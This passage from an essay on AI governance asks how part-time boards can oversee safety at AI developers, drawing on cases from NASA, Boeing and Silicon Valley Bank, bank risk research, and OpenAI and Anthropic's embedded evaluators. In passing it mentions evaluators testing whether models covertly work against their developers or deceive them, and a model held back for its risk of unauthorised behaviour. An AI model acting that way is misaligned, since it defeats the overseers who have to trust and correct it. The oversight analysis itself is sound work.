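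All nine members of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and two consultants resigned in September 2003, after the Columbia investigators and Congress criticised the panel's lack of influence, FlightGlobal reported. The panel's chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that the resignations would leave NASA and Congress free to "revitalize the Panel", according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). Some members said they resigned out of frustration that NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003).

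Two weeks later a dozen former members, three of whom had just resigned, claimed that NASA had dismissed or forced out people who argued with it about shuttle safety. Their statement, summarised in *Former ASAP members criticize shuttle funding* (2003), also blamed Congress and the White House for underfunding the shuttle. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the panel knew about the problems and told the people in charge, who didn't want to hear it.

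Congress then required the panel to report every year on NASA's safety culture and its compliance with the Columbia recommendations. Under NASA's current *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, the administrator appoints up to nine members for six years each, no more than four of them from NASA. They meet about four times a year. NASA pays the panel's costs of about $700,000 a year, which include up to two NASA employees as staff. The administrator also appoints one of these employees to call the meetings and approve the agendas.

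On paper, NASA chooses and pays for the members of the panel that oversees it, and has a say in what they discuss. The panel's main protection is that it also reports to Congress and holds public meetings, which makes it hard for NASA to hide the panel's advice, though NASA can still reject it.

The panel's advice has had more visible results lately. Its report of February 25, 2026 recommended that NASA re-examine Artemis III, then planned as the first landing of astronauts on the Moon since 1972. Two days later, as SpaceQ noted, NASA announced major changes to the programme, and Artemis III became a practice flight in Earth orbit. The report could not have caused the change by itself in two days, and Isaacman said in NASA's announcement that the agency was already changing course. He had taken office only in December, and a new administrator can call an old plan too risky without admitting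 a personal mistake.

In October 2026 the panel said it would soon make a similar recommendation about Artemis IV, which is now meant to land on the Moon. Smith (2026) reported its reasons in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*. NASA requires the lander to land once without a crew first, but doesn't require it to show that it can return to lunar orbit. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said the panel had heard that fuelling the lander would take 22 launches. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is building one of the landers, replied that it would take six to eight.

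The panel has nine members and meets four times a year, so it can't settle that dispute itself, but it did get Musk to state a figure in public. NASA wants to land before President Trump leaves office in January 2029, and the panel can't require it to delay.

### Boeing's board had no regular reports on safety

Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. In 2015, a Boeing engineer had asked colleagues whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

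Boeing stockholders sued the directors for the losses that the crashes had caused the company. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the case against the directors go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). A judge has to accept the stockholders' factual claims at that stage, before any trial, so the opinion doesn't establish that they are true.

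According to the stockholders, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on financial and legal matters. The board set aside no regular time for safety and had no established way to receive employees' safety complaints. None of Boeing's thousands of engineers was assigned to report regularly to the board on whether the company's aircraft were safe.

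Before the first crash, in October 2018, nobody had told the board that something might be wrong with the aircraft. The crash itself was a warning, but the directors mostly relied on the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe, and they did too little in the five months before the second crash. The stockholders alleged that the board ignored warning signs during that period, according to The D&O Diary (2021).

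#### What the law asks of directors

Directors of a Delaware company must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Stockholders who sue over it seldom win, because they have to show bad faith and not just carelessness.

The duty became more demanding in practice in 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court applied it to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that the courts treated food safety as "mission critical" for Blue Bell. Aircraft safety is at least as central to Boeing's business.

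In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the ruling in a series of cases in which outside directors faced possible personal liability after a safety disaster. According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn found that a majority of Boeing's directors faced a "substantial likelihood" of such liability, but the claims against the company's officers failed. JD Supra reported that the case later settled for $237.5 million. Insurers covered the payment, which probably lessened its effect on the directors.

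Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, and a court would presumably regard dangerous models as a central risk for either. Their directors would be in legal trouble if they had no system for hearing about such models. But a board that receives regular safety reports and believes them has probably done its duty, even if the reports are poor or misleading.

### What happened after Boeing's board acted

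Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. The company also set up a central safety organisation whose head reported partly to that committee. It had its engineers report to the chief engineer rather than mainly to the businesses whose aircraft they designed. These changes addressed the faults that the stockholders later described in court.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. Everyone survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Nobody had recorded the removal, so the inspectors didn't know they needed to check the work. A committee of directors that relies on staff for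 information can't learn about problems the staff don't know about.

An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the 737 Max crashes was already reviewing Boeing's safety culture when the accident happened, and it published its report about seven weeks later. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. It also found that reorganisation had made it harder for managers to retaliate against the Boeing engineers who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf, but that managers could still affect these engineers' pay and their chances of being laid off. The shuttle's safety specialists had similarly depended on the programme for money.

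At least one of these engineers may have faced such pressure. In September 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed an engineer to sign off a 737 Max that the engineer thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The FAA was satisfied enough with later improvements to let Boeing raise 737 Max production from 38 to 42 a month in October 2025.

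The committee had existed for more than four years when the panel blew out. The accident doesn't prove the committee was useless, since it may well have prevented others. But it does show that a board can have a committee, a reporting line and a legal reason to pay attention, and still oversee a factory that leaves out four bolts.

### Does it matter how senior the risk manager is?

Aircraft accidents are too rare to be a basis for comparing one maker's safety organisation with another's. Banks are easier to compare because there are many of them, they publish figures on their losses, and in 2007 a financial crisis tested them all at once.

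*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) used hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. The study is unusually useful here because its index did not simply count risk staff.

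Companies that scored well in 2006 held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that did so much damage in the crisis. Their shares also had a lower risk of severe losses in 2007 and 2008. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, the version published in The Journal of Finance in 2013, adds that these companies had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year tended to be followed by a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

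A cautious bank might both promote its risk manager and avoid risky loans, in which case the promotion didn't cause the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by comparing each bank with itself over time and adjusting for its size, profits and the chief executive's pay incentives. They also used a statistical method that allows for the effect of past risk on a bank's later choice of controls. These methods rule out many of the obvious alternative explanations, but not a change in attitude among a bank's leaders that affects both its controls and its lending.

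The index also combines the standing of the staff with the quality of the board's committee, so the main result can't show how much either contributes alone. Perhaps they only work together, since a well-paid risk officer is less useful when the committee is inattentive, and even an attentive committee needs someone senior who will tell it the truth.

Since the 2008 financial crisis, American law has required larger banks to have risk committees, and the largest to have chief risk officers as well. A bank can appoint a chief risk officer to comply, yet exclude that person from the meetings where it decides what to buy. An outsider couldn't tell this from the organisation chart.

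### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on March 10, 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. When the losses became public, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

The bank's staff knew enough to be worried, because its models had shown for years that it was taking more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed. In April 2022, managers changed the models' assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank still owned the same bonds.

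The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. The San Francisco Standard (2023) put the gap at roughly a year, while the bank's report to shareholders implies about eight months, from late April to late December. Over those eight months, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from below 0.5% to above 4%. It was a bad time to leave the job empty, but the vacancy can't have caused the original mistake, because the bank had already bought most of the bonds. Executives' pay also depended on short-term profits and the share price, and none of it was tied to managing risk.

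The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, found that the bank's board had failed to oversee senior managers and hold them accountable. Those managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, but in 2022 supervisors told the directors directly that the board's oversight and the bank's risk management were deficient. By the time the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

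So managers told the directors too little, and the directors didn't act enough on what they heard from outside. Yet the board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, and would have ranked among the more diligent in American banking if judged by its number of meetings.

The supervisors were full-time professionals who didn't work for the bank and had legal power over it, but they didn't stop the failure either. The Federal Reserve admitted that its staff had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and hadn't done enough to make it fix the ones they found. Weber thought rulers could protect themselves by having a source of information besides the officials in charge. The bank's directors had one in the supervisors, who sent them 31 warnings that the bank still hadn't dealt with when it collapsed.

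Reform has focused on bank supervisors. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, recommended guidance requiring examiners to consider future risks as well as current financial results. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, proposed stricter standards for boards in October 2023 but withdrew the proposal in March 2025, so those standards were never tested.

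## How can a part-time board keep its authority?

A board can gradually lose control because its members run out of time, depend on staff for information, choose among options that staff drafted, or grow too close to the people they oversee. No single rule addresses all four problems, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of any such rule at an AI developer. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, and it shows how a measure can fail more clearly than how much it would help.

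### Staff and a budget of the board's own

A board with its own analysts can have them read the raw test results, rerun a few tests and tell the members where the company's report is weak. This gives the board more time and a second account of the facts. The Aerospace Corporation could check rockets for itself in this way, but the shuttle's safety specialists couldn't. A board may not need many analysts, since two working full time could do the 3,600 hours of checking a year that a 100-person safety team's work might need.

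Three analysts would cost $3 million a year, at $1 million each for pay and computing power. That is a tenth of what Meta promised its Oversight Board for each year from 2024. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford it, but a company that funds the analysts year by year can cut the money after an unwelcome finding. An endowment of $75 million would fund them indefinitely at 4% a year. The analysts would be useless without access to the models, so the budget has to come with a right of access.

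### A safety chief whom only the board can dismiss

An employee whose next promotion depends on the chief executive has a reason to soften bad news. The head of safety or the internal auditor has less reason to do so if the board appoints them, sets their pay, and is the only body that can dismiss them. American banks with strong risk controls have a better record, which gives this some support.

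Executives can get around such a rule without dismissing anyone, by leaving the head of safety out of meetings or moving the testers to another department. The board would therefore also need a say in the safety department's budget and structure, which comes close to managing the department. Colleagues may also confide less in a head of safety they see as the board's informant.

An internal auditor is easier for a board to employ because an auditor checks other people's work and doesn't run the department that builds the safeguards.

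### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has proposed that developers borrow this arrangement from banks and other industries. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies a common model for dividing responsibility for risk. Researchers and product managers form the first line and deal with the risks their own work creates. Specialists in risk and compliance, the second line, advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the first two are doing their jobs and report to the board.

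*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for auditors because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and developers don't seem to follow best practice in managing such risks. An auditor would check whether staff ran the tests their policy required, on the version they planned to release, and whether a serious alarm reached someone who could act on it. The auditor wouldn't normally repeat a test, such as one of whether a model can help make a weapon. At OpenAI in spring 2026, an auditor checking how alarms were passed on might have found the gap that kept early signs of trouble from the people who could have stopped the hacking tests.

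*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical choices, including how much technical information auditors need and how often they should audit. A company must also choose between employees, who are easier to trust with secrets, and an outside firm, which is more independent.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. The auditors may also steer the board. Schuett cites an exploratory study of the "impression management techniques" that heads of audit use when reporting to audit committees.

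The main objection to the model is that more layers blur responsibility. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards raised it in 2013, after a run of banking scandals. The commission thought the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security, and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

Some arithmetic shows when the objection holds. If three independent checks each miss 30% of problems, 2.7% get past all three. But if each checker relaxes because two others are looking and so misses 70%, 34% get through, which is worse than one careful check. And if all three rely on the same risk report, they may all miss the same 30%. So the extra lines are worth having only if each has its own evidence and one named person answers for each decision. The 2025 paper leaves the division of work between auditors, outside evaluators,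 safety teams and boards to future research, so this part of the proposal seems unfinished.

### Documents and private meetings

A right to see every document stops staff from keeping more secrets than their work requires. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees have fairly broad rights to information. But members have to know what to ask for, and a company that hands over everything can give them more than they can read. A board with access to all the shuttle programme's files, for example, would have found 4,222 hazards that could destroy the vehicle.

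Private meetings help with this, because a tester can tell a board member in ten minutes which page matters. But if members meet only those employees who ask to see them, everyone will know who has complained. A board could avoid this by meeting a few randomly chosen testers every month without managers present. This takes a few hours and seems to be the easiest measure here. It fails if employees think they will lose their jobs for speaking candidly, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have led some to think so, whatever the real reason for it.

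### A default of no release

If a board has a reserved power and the default is no release, the company can't release until the board approves. Staff gain nothing by sending a proposal late, because the release stays blocked if the board runs out of time. The clearest evidence for giving a board this power comes from Axon, whose chief executive could ignore the ethics board's vote against armed drones.

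Requiring the board's approval can delay useful models when its members are busy. If this happens often, the company will press the board to delegate, and the delegates may well be staff. Employees can also describe a decision so that it falls outside the board's power. And a power over releases alone doesn't cover research prototypes like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The list of decisions reserved for the board should therefore include some made before a release, such as whether to restart a test after a serious incident, and the board should have the final say on what the list covers.

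### Two options and a written dissent

A board that receives a single proposal can only accept it or oppose the staff. If staff must present at least two realistic options, and the best case against the one they prefer, it is harder for them to steer the vote by leaving something out. The US Navy's reactor programme similarly asks for minority opinions. Charity boards tended to be more active where ordinary members could influence the agenda.

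The extra pages add little work, but staff can satisfy the rule with an option nobody would choose, such as a six-month hold, and a dissent that someone wrote only because it was their turn. It would be better to let the board's own analysts write the second option. Someone who really disagrees may also want the board, but not the chief executive, to know their name.

### Terms, rotation and cooling-off periods

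Overseers learn more the longer they serve, but they can also become friends with the people they oversee. Term limits reduce that risk at the expense of experience. Inexperience is probably the greater risk for Anthropic's trust at the moment, because it has one-year terms and new members. A single term of about six years, the length of a term on NASA's safety panel, seems a reasonable compromise if members leave at different times. Members limited to one term would also have no need to please anyone to be reappointed.

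A cooling-off period of, say, two years would have prevented Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from going straight from Anthropic's trust to its management. But it also shrinks the pool of candidates, particularly among technical researchers, who work mainly for a few developers. Board members can also get around the rule through consulting contracts unless it covers those too.

### Full-time members

If two of the four members of OpenAI's committee in 2024 had worked full-time, the safety staff would have put in about 89 hours for every hour the committee worked, instead of 400. The committee would still have had far too little time to do without analysts. The better argument for full-time members is that they would be at work when someone has to decide whether to restart a test.

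A full-time member loses some independence, however, because someone who lives on a board salary has more to lose by resigning. After a few years at the company, they may also start to think like an executive. Full-time oversight doesn't guarantee results either, since Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having full-time supervisors. Making only the chair full-time would limit the loss of independence.

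### Outside assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations that will work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
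| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as OpenAI trains it | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; public report |

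The assessors get much more access than outsiders usually do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. He welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships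 over time.

#### To whom do they report?

Transluce will give its complete findings to the SSC. The public version will leave out anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can ask for other redactions, but Transluce can say whether these affected its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

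Transluce's full report could give the SSC the independent source of information it has lacked. But SSC members would have to find time to read it, and a report that arrives after the six weeks can't affect a release made during them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely influence decisions.

The company also decides most of the terms. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and rules on requests for more access. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or raise concerns with the committee directly. That right matters because an early dispute has shown how much depends on access. In early December, Apollo's Alex Meinke said OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent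 Safety Audit*). Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation and said talks were continuing. There seems to be no public sign that the SSC has intervened.

OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Transluce is taking no payment beyond computing power, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked much like an ordinary contract, which may be useful to OpenAI but isn't oversight.

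Anthropic has gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication, out of concern for trade secrets.

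Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, has social ties to developers' employees, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The point about authority seems right, though a company can less easily take away METR's ability to embarrass it. NPR reported that METR's account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had prompted calls for new regulation.

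A safety board could supply some of the missing authority. If the SSC chose the assessors, set their scope and settled disputes over access, the company would no longer choose who examines it. Anthropic's trust already has some similar say over outside reviewers.

### What law and codes require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to describing a safety board. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers to manage severe risks from their most capable models, and following the code is a recognised way to show that they do. Under the code's safety chapter, a company should assign oversight of these risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. An executive who isn't responsible for research or products should monitor the risks, and someone supported by an internal audit function should provide assurance, an arrangement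 close to Schuett's three lines.

Under the code, everyone with such a responsibility should have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. A committee that wanted its own analysts could reasonably cite this passage. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who report severe risks to the authorities, and to remind them every year of the policy that protects them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on who is responsible for managing risk.

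California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies decide how to structure their safety governance. A large developer must publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance that ensures staff follow it, and comply with it. The law is stricter about reporting. It protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they disclose a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and share what they report with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives directors a source of information that managers don't control. But contractors and embedded assessors aren't covered employees, and a quarterly report can arrive too late to affect a release that is only days away.

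OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* also forbids retaliation and covers AI safety concerns as well as misconduct. But unlike a statute, it can be rewritten by the company.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires a framework similar to the one in California's law, but developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The amendments dropped an earlier ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act has no special protection for employees of AI developers, who have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Neither state requires developers to have a safety board.

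### Forty-eight hours to judge a release

Suppose a company sends its four-member committee a 180-page risk report at 6 p.m. on Thursday and wants to release the model at 6 p.m. on Saturday. Each member can spare five hours for the review. One in ten of the models that reach this stage has a dangerous flaw that the report misses. Releasing a sound model brings a benefit of 1, releasing a flawed one does harm of 5, and refusing either one has a value of 0.

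Members who have only the report can look for contradictions and question the people who wrote it. Suppose they catch one flaw in ten. They then approve a dangerous model in 9% of their decisions, and the average value of a decision is 0.9 − (0.09 × 5), or 0.45. This is better than refusing everything, so they are right to approve most models, even though about one approval in 11 will be a disaster.

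Now suppose the committee has three analysts with full access, each of whom can work 20 hours before the deadline. One picks 60 of the 2,000 records of the model's test sessions at random and spends 20 minutes on each. If the flaw shows up in 1.5% of the records, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.985⁶⁰, or about 60%. The other two talk to the testers and check that the company tested the right version. The estimate is cautious because it assumes these two find nothing.

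The analysts also raise a false alarm for 10% of sound models. After any alarm, the committee can delay the release for two weeks. The delay loses a tenth of the benefit but lets the company repair the flaw or show that there isn't one.

| | Report only | Report and right to delay | Analysts, no right to delay | Analysts and right to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model released | 9% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
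| Release refused or delayed | 1% | 1% | 15% | 15% |
| Average value | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The right to delay adds almost nothing by itself, because members who see only the report seldom find a reason to use it. It adds 0.14 when the committee also has analysts. If the committee could only approve or refuse, it would have to refuse after every alarm, because 40% of the alarms are real, and it would reject nine sound models in every hundred.

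All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common the signs of the flaw are. If they appeared in only one record in a thousand, the analyst would find a sign about 6% of the time, which is no better than reading the report. More time would help, so the committee might benefit from a rule that the 48 hours don't start until its analysts have the records.

### Who watches the board's own staff?

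By the following year, the members may be reading the analysts' four-page memo about the company's report instead of the report itself. The analysts would then choose what the board sees. The same thing happened at university research boards when their staff grew from one clerk to an office of specialists, and the staff of Meta's Oversight Board already shortlist its cases. A board that hires staff to avoid depending on the safety team may end up depending just as much on its own staff.

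This is less harmful if the analysts want what the board wants. Suppose the board in Aghion and Tirole's model relies on analysts who are as skilled as the staff but agree with the board 95% of the time instead of 80%. The members study even less, and learn the options for themselves only about 15% of the time, down from 28%. They have less real authority over the details, but they get the choice they would have made 88% of the time, up from 80%.

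The agreement may not last, though. An analyst may hope for a job on the safety team and go easy on it, or may raise too many alarms to justify the post. Members who learn the options for themselves 15% of the time could take years to notice. Fixed terms and a cooling-off period would reduce the temptation of a job. A second source, such as an internal auditor or an embedded assessor, would also help, because members would hear about disagreements between the two.

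The members can also check a little of the work themselves. Suppose each of the four picks one item a quarter that the analysts have cleared and reviews the original evidence. If the analysts were wrongly clearing one item in ten, those 16 checks would give the members about an 81% chance of finding at least one mistake within a year. This only works if members can recognise a mistake when they see it, so a board needs a few technical specialists among its members even when it has good staff.

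## How can an outsider tell whether a board governs or only ratifies?

To an outsider, a board's approvals look the same whether or not its members examined the proposals. To learn what directors do in private, finance researchers Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach obtained the full minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The directors almost always approved what the chief executive proposed, but many also asked questions and made changes before the vote.

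### What the minutes showed

In *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) found that directors saw only one option in 99% of cases and disagreed with the chief executive in 2.5%. Directors asked for more information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed, and took the initiative on 8.1%.

*What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), the working paper behind the article, uses minutes from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. The minutes covered one year at each company, between 2007 and 2009, and recorded what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv classified 2,459 decisions and updates by hand. An initiative could be minor, such as revising a few details of a lease, or major, such as working out which employees should get a company car and writing a new policy. She checked all her coding at least twice, but nobody else coded the minutes independently.

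The directors rejected a proposal outright in 0.9% of cases, and the other disagreements were partial. They disagreed least on business questions, at 1%, and more often on staff and benefits, at 4.5%. One chief executive chose a major new business partner and told the board afterwards, as an update, and the directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach still called these boards "active monitors". In 63% of meetings, the directors asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. But asking for more information is weak evidence of active monitoring, and how often directors did it ranged from 1% of issues at one company to 21% at another. The label therefore fits some of the eleven boards much better than others.

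The minutes also show that a board can approve a budget it disagrees with. Two boards thought their company's proposed budget was far too high. One made the chief executive write a new budget with large cuts. The other gave in and approved the original when its chief executive said that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence. Anyone who saw only the votes would think the second board had agreed with the budget.

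In another pair of companies, both boards approved an expensive early retirement plan, but they differed in the questions they asked and the time they took. One approved it almost immediately after hearing only the total cost. The other received detailed costs, asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire instead, and approved the plan at its next meeting.

Eleven state-linked companies in one small country are a narrow sample, and the minutes leave out private conversations. The directors earned only $185 to $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected directors with more money at stake to be more active, so safety boards might be too. But these directors mostly dealt with budgets, contracts and pay, which are easier for a part-time member to question than a test of whether a model can deceive its developers.

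### Why a record without vetoes says little

Suppose a working board blocks 5% of the proposals it receives, and a ratifying board blocks none. The working board has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of making 20 decisions without a block, so a ratifying board is only 2.8 times as likely to produce that record. Over 60 decisions, the working board's chance falls to 4.6%, and a ratifying board is about 22 times as likely to have a clean record.

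After 20 decisions, someone who started with even odds would be 74% sure that the board only ratified. After 60, they would be 96% sure. But a committee that voted on ten releases a year would take six years to reach 60 decisions, and most of its members might have changed by then.

The result also depends heavily on how often a working board says no. The lower two rates below are those of the Israeli boards.

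| Share of proposals a working board blocks | No block in 20 decisions favours ratification by | No block in 60 decisions favours ratification by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 2.5% (full or partial disagreement) | 1.7 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 0.9% (outright refusal) | 1.2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

A strong board can also look passive because staff anticipate its refusals. Suppose a board would block five of every 100 proposals, but staff foresee four of those refusals and don't submit those proposals. The board then receives 96 proposals and blocks one. A run of 60 decisions without a block is only 1.9 times as likely from a board that never blocks anything as from this one. As staff get better at predicting what the board will refuse, it vetoes fewer proposals, even though it influences more of what they do.

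OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The report doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

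The staff may have applied their own standards or expected the committee to refuse, or the committee may have asked them to wait. Politics may have mattered too, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI could have made the same public announcement in every case. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the delay but said outsiders needed a way to find out how OpenAI reached such decisions, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

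### Better signs, and who can see them

Directors' actions before a vote are more informative than the vote itself, because directors intervene beforehand more often than they vote no. The Israeli boards asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal on 19.2% of issues. If a working board did so at that rate and a ratifying board never did, a run of 20 issues with no such action would be about 70 times as likely from a ratifying board as from a working one. That ratio is too high, because the actions clustered around certain subjects, such as audits and purchases, and a working board could easily take no action on a run of other subjects. Even so, 20 issues on which nobody asked or changed anything would be much more worrying than 20 approvals.

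The best sign that a board governs is a change between the proposal and the decision, such as an added safeguard, a narrower release or a later date. Outsiders can rarely see this change because they don't know what staff first proposed. Staff can also fake one by including something they expect the board to remove. The time between the report and the vote is harder to fake, but it is also private unless the company publishes both dates.

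Control of the agenda matters because a board can't change a decision it receives as an update, like the choice of business partner in Israel. Outsiders can learn who controls the agenda if the board's rules are public. The charter of NASA's safety panel shows that a NASA employee approves its agendas. Outsiders can spot staff who answer to the board somewhat more easily, through job advertisements, announcements and a charity's tax returns, although the returns come out late.

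Board vacancies are usually public, and they may matter more than they seem to. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that disagreement with the chief executive was about 20% more likely with each additional director at a meeting, and that larger boards also asked for more information. Controversial meetings may attract more directors, but a vacancy still leaves one fewer person to ask questions.

Outsiders can use a board's published reasons to check whether its members understood the risk. But staff may have written those reasons, and a safety board has good grounds to withhold some details. A decision against management's advice is the clearest sign that a board makes its own decisions, but outsiders seldom hear of such a decision unless a member resigns or someone testifies.

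Public announcements can also hide a board's firmest decisions. Four of the eleven Israeli companies replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, during the year studied. Boards forced at least two of those departures that could have looked voluntary from outside. In one case, the company announced only that the chief executive had accepted another job, and thanked him for his contribution. The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is to choose directors. If its trustees privately persuaded a director to leave, the public might likewise see only an ordinary resignation.

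### What is public about the SSC and the LTBT

In the table, "documented" means a public statement or record supports the sign, "denied" means one contradicts it, and "unknown" means there seems to be no clear public evidence either way.

| Sign of a working board | Visible from outside? | SSC | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals change before the decision | Rarely | Documented for release dates; unknown for safeguards | Unknown |
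| Members have enough time between report and vote | Only if the company publishes the dates | Unknown | Unknown |
| Members control the agenda | Only if the rules are public | Unknown | Unknown in practice |
| Staff answer to the board | Partly | Denied for safety researchers in May 2026; unknown for other staff | Unknown |
| Every seat is filled | Usually | Unknown; the number of seats does not seem to be public | Denied in late October 2026, when one of five seats was empty |
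| The board publishes its reasons | Yes | Denied; in 2025 the chair called its proceedings confidential | Unknown for particular decisions; a short yearly commentary is documented |
| The board decides against management's advice | Rarely | Documented by two formal requests for delay | Unknown |

Most of what is known about the SSC's conduct comes from Zico Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Without the lawsuit, the two entries marked "documented" might well be marked "unknown".

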